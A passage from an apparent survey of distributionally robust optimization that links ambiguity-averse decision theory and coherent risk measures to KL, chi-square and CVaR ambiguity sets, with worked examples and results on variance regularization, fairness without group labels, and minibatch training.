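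Four of their six axioms are routine. The person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive. An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Small changes to an option do not change its ranking abruptly. The person prefers at least one option to another.

The other two axioms replace Savage's sure-thing principle or, in this framework, the independence axiom. Independence requires that if someone prefers $f$ to $g$, then mixing each of them with any third option $h$ preserves the preference. Ellsberg's urn shows why people might violate it. A bet on red has a worst-case value of 33.3, and a bet on black has a worst-case value of 0. If each is mixed half-and-half with a bet on yellow, the black-yellow mixture wins with probability 1/3 however many of the 60 balls are black, so its value is 33.3. The red-yellow mixture could be worth as little as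 16.7. Mixing reverses the order because yellow hedges black but not red.

Certainty independence applies the rule only when $h$ is a sure outcome, the same in every state. Mixing in a sure outcome provides no hedge, so people have no such reason to change their preference.

Uncertainty aversion says that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The black and yellow bets are an example: each has a worst case of 0, and the coin toss between them is worth 33.3. (Ellsberg noted that players allowed to toss such a coin might answer differently, and had therefore ruled it out.)

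The theorem says that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that the person prefers $f$ to $g$ if and only if

$$\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\;>\;\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

Economists call this maxmin expected utility. If we define loss as negative utility, the person minimizes worst-case expected loss, which is the DRO problem with $C$ as the ambiguity set. The axioms also determine $C$ uniquely, so in principle an observer could work it out from enough choices.

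In the proof, each option's value is the utility of the sure outcome that the person finds equally good. Certainty independence implies that doubling all utilities doubles this value and that adding a constant to them adds the same constant to the value. Uncertainty aversion makes the value concave, so for each option there is a linear function of the utilities that equals the value at that option and is never below it elsewhere. The other axioms ensure that its coefficients are non-negative and sum to one, so each linear function is an expected utility under some probability distribution. An option's value is its lowest expected utility under these distributions, from which $C$ is built.

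### The same theorem for financial risk

Work on capital requirements in finance led to the same formula. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) examined the rules that exchanges and regulators used to measure risk and proposed four properties a good measure should have. If one position loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high. Adding a certain loss of 10 raises the risk by 10. Doubling a position doubles its risk. The risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

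A measure with these properties is called coherent, and under mild technical conditions each one has the form

$$\text{risk}(L)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]$$

for some set $\mathcal{P}$. The argument is the one behind maxmin expected utility with the signs reversed.

Value at risk, a common rule, violates the condition about combining positions. It is the smallest loss that a position exceeds with a probability of at most, say, 5%. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of losing 100. Each has a 5% value at risk of zero, but the pair has a 7.84% chance of at least one default, so its value at risk is 100. CVaR, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, is coherent. Here it is 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the pair.

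Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this equivalence to explain why DRO controls large losses. The equivalence also means that one cannot tell from the formula alone why someone uses it. A bank that fully trusts its loss distribution but dislikes bad years solves the same problem as a bank that doubts the distribution.

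### A penalty in place of a boundary

A worst case over a set treats every distribution inside as fully admissible and every one outside as impossible. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced the boundary with a cost. Their variational preferences rank options by

$$\min_{Q}\;\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[u(f)]+c(Q)\big\},$$

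where $c(Q)$ is large for distributions that the person finds implausible. Setting $c$ to zero inside a set and to infinity outside it brings back maxmin expected utility. The axiom that changes is certainty independence. The weaker version lets a ranking depend on how much of a sure outcome goes into the mixture, provided it does not depend on which sure outcome it is.

The best-known member of this family, multiplier preferences, came from macroeconomics. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted methods from engineering control and set $c(Q)=\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, where $P$ is the best guess and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ departs from it. A high $\theta$ means strong trust in $P$, and an infinite $\theta$ gives ordinary expected utility. Hansen and Sargent also studied a version with a hard limit on the KL divergence, which is a maxmin rule over what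 DRO calls a divergence ball. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes that economists mostly use the penalty because it is easier to work with.

The penalty explains the remark about pennies. Suppose the urn has 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, with even odds as the best guess, $\theta=100$, and utility equal to dollars. A bet that pays 100 dollars on red is worth 38.0 dollars, compared with 50 for the same bet on an urn with known even odds. For a prize of one dollar, the values are 0.499 and 0.50. The discount for not knowing the odds falls from 24% to 0.25% because, with a small prize, moving far from $P$ adds more to the penalty than it takes off the expected payoff. Under maxmin, the discount would be the same percentage for both prizes.

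But the minimum in the multiplier model equals $-\theta\log\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(-u(f)/\theta)]$, which depends only on the distribution of payoffs under $P$. Strzalecki points out that if the theory treats all uncertainty alike, a person who follows it chooses exactly like someone who fully trusts $P$ but is more averse to risk. In Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, with an even split as $P$, the red and black bets would then have the same value, so the model would not predict the preference for red. To recover that preference, the theory must exclude known odds from the minimization, as the calculation for the two urns did. An experimenter can then measure risk aversion from choices between known odds and $\theta$ from the discount on unknown odds.

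### Averaging over distributions

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, dropped the minimum altogether. The person has a probability $\mu$ over the distributions that might be true, and ranks options by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]\big)\big].$$

The inner average is the expected utility if $\pi$ is the true distribution. The function $\varphi$ transforms this expected utility before the outer average. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the two averages combine into one and the person's preferences follow ordinary expected utility. If $\varphi$ is concave, distributions under which the option does badly lower its value more than favorable ones raise it.

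Suppose the player thinks the 60 uncertain balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and $\varphi$ is the square root. The black bet has an expected prize of 66.7 if they are all black and 0 if they are all yellow. Averaging the square roots and squaring the result gives 16.7, half of what red is worth. Red or yellow is worth 62.2, and black or yellow is worth 66.7. The model therefore matches the common choices of red over black and of black or yellow over red or yellow. Its values are less pessimistic than the maxmin values, which were 0 for black and 33.3 for red or yellow.

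Klibanoff and colleagues argue that the model separates what a person believes about the odds, in $\mu$, from how much the person dislikes not knowing them, in $\varphi$. A maxmin set combines the two, so a wide interval for black might come from someone who knows very little or from someone who is very cautious. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, disputed the separation with two more thought experiments in Ellsberg's style, and defenders of the model have answered that the experiments leave its foundations intact. The model is also hard to apply in practice, because someone who cannot say how likely a black ball is must now say how likely each composition of the urn is.

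This is easier for a statistician with data, because Bayesian methods produce such a probability. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) applies the smooth model to machine learning by treating the data distribution as the unknown. Its $\mu$ is a Dirichlet process, a Bayesian model whose random draws are distributions. After $n$ observations, the average of those draws gives weight $n/(n+\alpha)$ to the sample and $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ to a prior guess, which counts as much as roughly $\alpha$ observations.

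When $\varphi$ is linear, training minimizes the expected loss under this blend. With 90 observations and $\alpha = 10$, the objective is 90% ordinary average loss and 10% loss under the prior guess, and the prior term acts as regularization. Bariletto and colleagues therefore classify this kind of regularized ERM as neutral towards ambiguity. When $\varphi$ curves upwards, training is more cautious because it gives more weight to distributions on which the model does badly. They report good accuracy and stability in simulations and on real data. The user picks $\alpha$, the prior guess and the curvature of $\varphi$ instead of a radius.

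### Whose set is it?

Kuhn and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as a theoretical underpinning of DRO, which is right about the form of the problem. Anyone who accepts the axioms should take a worst case over some set of distributions, and solving DRO problems with one fixed set and a fixed loss satisfies the axioms.

The theorem does not help an analyst choose the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler start with a person's choices and infer $C$ from them, whereas a DRO analyst starts with a set and derives the choice. The market trader took the open stall on a single forecast of rain and the covered one on an interval. Both ways of choosing satisfy every axiom, so the axioms cannot show that either radius was wrong. Nor do they favour DRO over ERM, because ERM is the case where the set contains only one distribution.

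What analysts use to choose a set is of a different kind. Often they pick one for its tractability, as with the moment sets that turn into semidefinite programs. Or they calibrate it as a confidence region, as Delage and Ye did. This needs no assumption about anybody's tastes. It does require the analyst to choose a confidence level, and Zeng and Lam warn that the resulting bound on the loss may be loose. (Gilboa and Schmeidler mention a similar reading, in which $C$ is the given set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their axioms then support the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950.)

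The theorem does not cover DRO models whose ambiguity sets vary with the decision, because its rule evaluates every option over the same set. Sets that vary in this way reduced the cost gap in the inventory experiments mentioned earlier.

Kuhn and colleagues also cite evidence that aversion to ambiguity is deep-seated. Brain imaging shows more activity in the amygdala, which helps process emotion, when people face unknown odds, and rhesus monkeys prefer known odds when they gamble for juice. These findings make it more likely that users will be comfortable with a worst-case rule, but they do not show that the rule leads to better outcomes. Ellsberg declined to judge whether the people who broke Savage's rules were being foolish.

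### The least favourable distribution

A Bayesian, who holds that a decision-maker should settle on one distribution and optimize for it, has reason to object to all of these rules except ordinary expected utility. But in many DRO problems the robust decision is also a Bayesian one. Choosing a decision after learning the distribution can never be worse than choosing it before, so

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\min_x\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,Z)]\;\le\;\min_x\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,Z)].$$

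The sides are equal under standard conditions: the ambiguity set and the set of available decisions are convex and compact, and the expected loss is continuous and convex in the decision. There is then a saddle point, a decision $x^*$ and a distribution $Q^*$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x^*,Z)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell(x^*,Z)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell(x,Z)]$$

for every $Q$ in the set and every decision $x$. By the left inequality, $Q^*$ is the worst distribution for $x^*$. By the right one, $x^*$ is the best decision for someone who believes $Q^*$. Statisticians call $Q^*$ the least favourable distribution.

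In Scarf's newsvendor problem, the worst-case distribution for the robust order of 122.5 puts demand at 85 with probability 0.8 and at 160 with probability 0.2. A Bayesian who believed this distribution would find the order optimal, but would expect the same profit from any order between 85 and 160, because each extra copy costs 2 and brings in 10 with probability 0.2. Singling out 122.5 requires the other distributions in the ambiguity set.

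The conditions matter, as the trader's three stalls show. The open stall loses 10 on a wet day, the umbrella stall loses 6 on a dry day, and the covered stall always loses 4. If the chance of rain is between 10% and 50%, the covered stall has the lowest worst-case expected loss. Yet no Bayesian would choose it, because the open stall has a lower expected loss when the chance of rain is below 40%, and the umbrella stall does when it is above 33.3%. The worst-case and Bayesian choices differ because the trader must pick a single stall. If the trader can divide the stock, putting three-eighths of it in the open stall and five-eighths in the umbrella stall loses 3.75 in any weather, always less than the covered stall loses. The least favourable chance of rain is then 37.5%, where the open and umbrella stalls both have an expected loss of 3.75.

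The saddle point gives the Bayesian a way to test a DRO decision by checking whether $Q^*$ is a plausible belief, as Wang, Glynn and Ye did when they objected to two-point demand. If $Q^*$ is absurd, the ambiguity set probably needs more information in it. The saddle point is also a defense against the charge that the DRO user is irrational, since a consistent person with one belief could have made the same decision. The user did not need to know that belief in advance.

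The answer applies to only one decision at a time. If the newsvendor's cost falls from 2 to 1, the least favourable demand changes from 85 or 160 to 90 or 190, although nobody has learned anything new about demand. A Bayesian's beliefs about demand would not change with the cost. Ellsberg saw the same pattern in the urn, where the implied probabilities depended on the payoffs, and stressed that the cautious player does not expect the worst. Choosing red over black fits a belief that there are fewer than 30 black balls, and choosing black or yellow over red or yellow fits a belief that there are more than 30, so no single belief can explain both of these common choices.

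## 2013 to 2021: divergence balls, variance and tail risk

A divergence set leaves the observed data points where they are and changes only how much each one counts. Ordinary training gives each of $n$ points the weight $1/n$. Another distribution over the same points gives point $i$ the weight $q_i$, so the ratio $nq_i$ is 1 if nothing has changed and 2 if the point counts double. An f-divergence adds up a cost for these ratios,

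$$D_f(q)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(nq_i),$$

where $f$ is a convex function that equals zero, its lowest value, at 1. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. (Some papers omit the factor ½, which doubles every radius.) The ambiguity set, often called a divergence ball, contains all weights with $D_f(q)\le r$.

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, made the general case for such sets. They asked that an ambiguity set agree with the data, have a statistical meaning and leave a problem that solvers can handle. The statistical meaning comes from a classical result about data in $m$ categories. After $N$ observations, a 95% confidence set for the true probabilities is approximately a divergence ball around the observed frequencies, with radius

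$$r=\frac{f''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95},$$

where the last factor is the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

The market trader has 100 recorded days, 30 of them wet, so there are two categories, wet and dry. The 95% point is then 3.84 and the radius is 0.0192. The chi-square ball of that radius contains every chance of rain from 0.21 to 0.39, the same interval that the usual margin of error gives.

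As for solvers, Ben-Tal and colleagues showed that nearly all the common divergences lead to convex problems that computers can solve in polynomial time.

### The KL ball

For a fixed model with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the worst case over a KL ball is

$$\max_q\ \sum_i q_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\le r,\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

Replace the limit on the divergence by a price $a>0$ per unit of it. The quantity to maximize becomes

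$$ar+\sum_i q_i\ell_i-a\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to the same constant, since the weights must sum to one, gives $\log(nq_i)=\ell_i/a-\text{constant}$. The worst-case weights are therefore

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/a}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/a}}.$$

Substituting them back cancels the terms in $q_i\ell_i$ and leaves $ar+a\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/a}\big)$. For any price this is an upper bound on the worst case, because a distribution inside the ball never pays more than $ar$. The lowest such bound equals the worst case, so

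$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{a>0}\;\Big\{ar+a\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/a}\big]\Big\}.$$

The problem now requires a search over one number instead of $n$ weights. For a fixed $a$, the second term is the formula from Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, with the signs reversed because it concerns losses.

The weights grow exponentially with the loss. With nine losses of 1, one loss of 11 and a radius of 0.02, the best $a$ is about 17.4. The weight on the largest loss rises from 0.10 to 0.165, which is 1.8 times the weight on each of the others, and the worst-case loss is 2.65, compared with an average of 2. At a radius of 0.5, $a$ falls to 4.6 and the largest loss gets 8.8 times the weight of each of the others. At that $a$, a loss of 21 would get 78 times the weight of a loss of 1.

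According to Kuhn and colleagues, Hu and Hong showed in 2013 that a single chance constraint that must hold for every distribution in a KL ball is equivalent to an ordinary one with a smaller allowed probability of violation. For the grid operator who accepts an overload 5% of the time, a ball of radius 0.02 around the normal distribution lowers that limit to about 1.8%. The operator can then schedule 89.5 MW, compared with 91.8 MW when trusting the normal distribution fully and 78.2 MW when trusting only the mean and variance.

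### The chi-square ball

The chi-square worst case has an even simpler form. Write $q_i=1/n+u_i$, where the changes $u_i$ sum to zero, and let $\bar\ell$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the losses. Then

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell),$$

and the limit on the divergence becomes $\sum_i u_i^2\le 2r/n$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the last sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths, $\sqrt{2r/n}\cdot\sqrt n\,s$. The bound is exact when the changes are proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$, so

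$$\max_{D(q)\le r}\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sqrt{2r}\,s,\qquad q_i=\frac1n\Big(1+\sqrt{2r}\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\Big).$$

The worst-case weights here grow in a straight line with the loss.

The ten losses have mean 2 and standard deviation 3. With a radius of 0.02, $\sqrt{2r}$ is 0.2 and the worst-case expected loss is $2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 2.6$. The last point's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.16, and the other nine fall from 0.10 to about 0.093.

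The formula holds only while no weight is negative. For these losses, it holds up to a radius of 4.5, where the last point has all the weight and the worst case is 11. If nine losses are 11 and one is 1, the weight on the point with loss 1 reaches zero at a radius of 0.056. Beyond that radius the formula overstates the worst case, giving 13 at a radius of 0.5 although no loss exceeds 11.

*Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) notes that minimizing over the distribution instead of maximizing, as Jiang and Xie proposed in 2024, changes the plus sign to a minus. The ten losses would then score 1.4. This optimistic choice suits someone who suspects that the loss of 11 is a recording error.

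KL and chi-square both belong to the Cressie-Read family of divergences. In the notation of *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026), each member bounds the average of $(nq_i)^c$ for some power $c$. Chi-square has $c=2$, and KL is the limit as $c$ approaches 1. A higher power penalizes large weights more heavily.

### Capped weights

CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, is also the worst-case average loss over a set of reweightings. The only limit on these reweightings is that no point may have more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. The worst distribution gives the points with the highest losses this maximum weight and the rest none. For example, suppose one of ten equally weighted points has a loss of 11 and the others have a loss of 1. With $\alpha=20\%$, the maximum weight is 0.5, so half the weight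 goes to the point with loss 11 and half to one of the others. The CVaR is 6, the average of the two worst losses.

Its dual also needs one extra number. For any threshold $\eta$,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i\;\le\;\eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)^+\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)^+,$$

where $(\ell_i-\eta)^+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. Choosing $\eta$ so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses lies above it makes both inequalities exact. For the ten losses $\eta=1$ works, and the right-hand side is $1+10/2=6$. Training for tail risk is therefore ordinary minimization of an average, with the threshold as one more parameter.

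CVaR also bounds the average loss of groups that nobody has labelled. If a group makes up at least 20% of the data, moving all the weight evenly onto it multiplies each member's weight by at most 5. The ambiguity set for the 20% CVaR includes that distribution, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the 20% CVaR.

### Penalizing variance

The chi-square formula caught the attention of statisticians because a variance term also appears in standard bounds on a model's true loss. If two models have the same average loss on a sample, the average is less certain for the one whose losses vary more. The bounds take the form

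$$\text{true loss}\;\le\;\text{sample average}+C_1\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance}}{n}}+\frac{C_2}{n}.$$

ERM minimizes only the sample average of the loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, proposed adding a variance penalty by solving a DRO problem with a chi-square ball of radius $\rho/n$. The worst-case expected loss over this ball is the sample average plus $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}/n}$, up to an error of order $1/n$, so $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

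Their main theorem applies to bounded losses. With high probability the trained model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta\Big\{R(\theta)+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2\rho}{n}\mathrm{Var}(\ell(\theta))}\Big\}+\frac{C\rho}{n},$$

where $R$ is the true expected loss and $\rho$ must be large enough for the complexity of the model class, roughly $d\log n$ for a linear model with $d$ parameters. If some model has both a low true loss and a low variance, training finds one almost as good, with a shortfall of order $1/n$ up to logarithms. The usual guarantee for ERM has a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt n$.

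Duchi and Namkoong built an example that shows this advantage. Each observation is −1, 0 or 1, with −1 and 1 equally likely, and the task is to estimate the median, which is 0. The loss of an estimate $\theta$ is $|\theta-x|-|x|$. Suppose 0 has probability 1% and the sample has 10,000 observations. ERM returns 1 when more than half the sample is 1, and −1 when more than half is −1. It makes one of these errors about 30% of the time, and each has a true loss of 0.01. The estimate 0 has zero loss on every observation, so its loss has zero variance. With their choice of $\rho=3\log n$, minimizing the robust objective returns 0 unless the share of 1s or of −1s exceeds about 53.7%, which is more than eight standard deviations above its mean.

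They call the example contrived and prove that the method cannot beat ERM everywhere. For linear regression with normal errors, least squares is essentially optimal. In large samples the robust estimate has the same variance as the ERM estimate, but it is biased in the direction that makes the losses more uniform. The bias disappears when a small change in the model does not alter the spread of its losses, as in correctly specified linear regression.

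### Why the robust version is convex

Adding a variance penalty directly is an older idea, but it usually gives a non-convex problem, in which an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose the data are −1 and 1 in equal numbers and the loss is $|\theta-x|$. The average loss is 1 when $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, and $|\theta|$ otherwise. The standard deviation is $|\theta|$ when $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, and 1 otherwise. With a penalty of twice the standard deviation, the objective has slope 2 as $\theta$ increases from 0 to 1 and slope 1 after that, so it is not convex, because a convex function's slope never decreases.

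The robust objective is a maximum of weighted averages of the losses, with non-negative weights. If the losses are convex, so is each average, and so is their maximum. In the example, a ball with $\sqrt{2r}=2$ is large enough to put all the weight on the worse of the two points, so the robust objective is $1+|\theta|$. The robust objective equals the variance-penalized objective when $\sqrt{2r}\le1$, and those are exactly the values for which the penalized objective is convex.

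Beyond that point, the variance penalty implicitly gives some points negative weight, so the penalized objective falls when a model does worse on them. With a penalty of four standard deviations, the ten losses score $2+12=14$. A better model that cuts the nine small losses from 1 to 0 has mean 1.1 and standard deviation 3.3, which gives a worse score of 14.3. The robust objective with the same large radius is 11 for both models, and it never rises when a loss falls.

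### Results on rare classes

Duchi and Namkoong tested the method on predicting where the HIV-1 protease enzyme cuts a protein. The data had 6,590 examples, of which 1,360 were cuts. The table gives error rates on held-out data, averaged over 50 random splits.

| Training | All examples | Cuts (rare) | No cut (common) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| Robust, $\rho=100$ | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
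| Robust, $\rho=10{,}000$ | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

The rare class gained about four points, with almost no loss on the common one. On 804,414 Reuters news articles, the classifier's recall on economics, the rarest category, rose from 67.6% to 76.8%, while its precision on that category fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. Increasing $\rho$ another tenfold cut precision to 74.8%.

The theorem does not explain these gains. On the protein data, $\rho=10{,}000$ with about 5,900 training examples gives a radius of 1.7. The guarantee is uninformative at that radius because its last term exceeds the largest possible loss. A ball that large contains every distribution spread evenly over 23% of the data, so the method was protecting against high loss on hard subsets and no longer correcting for sampling error. The average logistic loss, which the models were trained on, rose from 0.17 to 0.30 on held-out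 data while the error rate improved. Duchi and Namkoong report that they cannot explain this.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, made protection of hard subsets the main purpose. They consider a service, such as a speech recognizer, that its owner retrains regularly on data from current users. The users belong to groups, but the owner knows neither who belongs to which group nor how many groups there are. In each round, a fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of group $k$ stays, where $R_k$ is the group's average loss and $\nu$ falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ new users join:

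$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k.$$

If $b_k$ new users join group $k$ each round and existing users stay with probability $\nu$, the group's size settles at $b_k/(1-\nu)$. When the probability of staying equals the model's accuracy, a group with 90% accuracy settles at ten times its intake and one with 50% accuracy at twice its intake. The smaller group then supplies less of the next training set, so its losses have less weight in the ERM objective.

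Under ERM, groups that start out equal in size can become unequal. Suppose one group's data are all 1 and the other's are all −1, and the loss is squared error, so that ERM predicts the overall mean. When the groups are equal, the mean is 0 and each group's loss is 1. Suppose also that users stay with probability $e^{-\text{loss}}$, and that chance makes one group larger and the other smaller by a small fraction $s$. The mean moves to $s$, the larger group's loss falls to about $1-2s$, and the smaller group's rises to about $1+2s$. After departures and new arrivals, the lead is $3s/e$, or about $1.10s$, so it grows by about a tenth each round. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for this instability, which depends on how strongly the groups' interests conflict and how sharply users react to losses. If the loss is absolute error, ERM predicts the median, which jumps to the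 larger group's value as soon as the sizes differ, and no retention function makes equality stable.

They minimize the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball in each round. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, its distribution is a reweighting of the whole, so a large enough ball contains it and the robust loss bounds the group's loss. They use the radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, with chi-square defined without the ½, but $1/\alpha-1$ is enough, because the weights never exceed $1/\alpha$ and average 1, so the mean of their squares is at most $1/\alpha$. For a group of 10%, the radius can be 9 instead of 81. The owner needs a lower limit on the size of the groups to protect, but no group labels.

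In dual form, the worst case is

$$\min_\eta\;\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[((\ell-\eta)^+)^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

Hashimoto and colleagues tune the threshold $\eta$ as a hyperparameter and minimize the average squared excess of the loss over $\eta$, which takes a small change to ordinary training code. Examples with losses below $\eta$ contribute nothing, and squaring gives the largest losses the most weight.

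A further result shows that no group ever falls below the minimum share if every group starts above it, newcomers keep arriving in sufficient proportion, and the robust loss stays below a stated level in each round. The paper acknowledges that the condition on the robust loss is hard to verify in practice.

In a simulation with two groups, a single linear classifier could serve both well, but the best classifier for either group alone was only 50% accurate on the other. Under ERM, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while under DRO it stayed at about 80%. Even when the minority was 1% of the data, its accuracy under DRO was 75%.

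The experiment with people tested autocomplete for tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard-American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, with ERM and with DRO, at five different proportions of the two dialects. They then asked 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to retype tweets using one of the ten systems, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using it. They fed these answers into the retention model. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 4.0 with DRO compared with 3.7 with ERM, and the retention rate was 0.85 compared with 0.70. Both figures were slightly lower with DRO for the majority dialect.

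This is evidence that the method changes how the product feels to use, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop. The loop was simulated from workers' stated intentions, and nobody left the service. The workers also typed whichever dialect they were assigned. Their comments suggested that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, which the training loss did not measure.

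Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The worst-case distribution puts more weight on whichever examples have high losses. These may not correspond to any group that has suffered discrimination, and some may be mislabelled. The bound is tight when losses differ mostly between groups, and loose when a group with a low average loss has a few very high ones. It is looser still when the loss is simply 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Every mistake then has the same loss, so the robust loss depends only on the overall error rate and rises with it, and minimizing the robust loss is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary error rate.

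### Training on small batches

Large models learn from small random batches, because the average gradient over a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the data. In DRO the batch estimate is biased, since the weight of each example depends on the losses of all the others. Recomputing every loss before each step would be too slow.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) analysed the obvious shortcut of solving the worst-case problem inside each batch and stepping along the reweighted gradient. For CVaR at 20%, that means training on the worst fifth of each batch. The resulting estimate of the worst-case loss is always biased downwards. In the dual, the full problem minimizes over one threshold $\eta$ for all the data, while the shortcut minimizes over a separate threshold for each batch, and an average of minimums is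 never larger than the minimum of the average. The optimizer's curse comes from the same inequality.

For the ten losses, whose true CVaR is 6, the average batch value is:

| Batch size | Average CVaR within the batch |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 5.58 |
| 20 | 5.86 |
| 50 | 5.99 |

Levy and colleagues prove that, in general, the bias for CVaR shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is now the batch size. If the losses are spread out smoothly, it shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Replacing a hard limit with a chi-square penalty also gives $1/n$.

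For convex losses, the number of gradients needed then depends on neither the size of the dataset nor the number of parameters. CVaR needs about $1/\alpha$ times as many gradients as ERM, so protecting the worst 1% takes roughly a hundred times as many. A matching lower bound shows that no method of this type can do much better. A variant that corrects the bias with an occasional large batch reaches the optimal number of gradients without assuming smooth losses, but its noisier steps made it slower than plain batches in the paper's experiments.

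Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, training with batches of 5,000 came within 2% of the best objective in 16.5 minutes, compared with 380 minutes for the full-data method. The bias was negligible for almost every batch size above 10. Accuracy on the ten worst ImageNet classes rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point. On a mixture of 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones, the loss on the worst subgroup fell by 17.5% to 27% with little change in the average. The gains were mainly in the loss and less in accuracy, the reverse of what Duchi and Namkoong had found.

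DRO methods had not caught on in deep learning, partly because deep networks are not convex. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons. Most of the methods use plain gradient steps, while practitioners prefer optimizers such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Many require a separate weight for every example, although a user may want one weight per class or data source. Methods that compute the exact KL weights also have trouble early in training, when a high loss may only mean that the network hasn't learned much yet, and the exponentials can become too large to compute.

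Their optimizer, ALSO, keeps a running set of weights instead. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses in the current batch, uses a KL penalty to pull all the weights back towards a reference distribution, and updates the network with an Adam step on the reweighted loss. If the weights never change, ALSO is the same as Adam. They prove that ALSO converges to a point where the gradient of the robust objective is nearly zero, which is the usual standard for non-convex problems.

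ALSO had the best average result on 11 of 14 tabular datasets, compared with AdamW (the standard variant of Adam), fixed weights and four earlier DRO methods. The margins were small, with error less than half a percent lower than AdamW's on six of the eight datasets with a numerical target. The batch method of Levy and colleagues beat AdamW on seven of the 14 datasets, lost on six and tied on one, about what chance would give. ALSO's gains were clearer on an image task where Feoktistov and colleagues removed most of the examples of one class from the training data but kept the test data balanced. Its lead was largest when one class outnumbered the other by 30 to 1 or more. Feoktistov and colleagues call DRO redundant where the data have no such imbalance.

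### Points outside the sample

Every distribution in a KL or chi-square ball around the sample puts weight only on points in the sample. The worst case for the ten losses therefore never exceeds 11, however large the radius. If a newsvendor's records show demand between 60 and 140, no radius is large enough to account for a demand of 160. Hashimoto and colleagues could protect a minority that made up 1% of the data, but they could not have protected a group with no members in the data, because it has no weight to increase.

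Some other f-divergences do allow new values. Under the definitions that Ben-Tal and colleagues use, moving probability to a value with no observations makes the KL and chi-square divergences infinite, but the Hellinger and total variation distances stay finite. The user must still list the possible new values, and the divergence does not depend on how far they are from the observed ones. Moving 5% of the probability from a demand of 100 to an unseen 101 gives the same total variation distance as moving it to an unseen 10,000.

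## 2015 to 2025: Wasserstein balls and regularization

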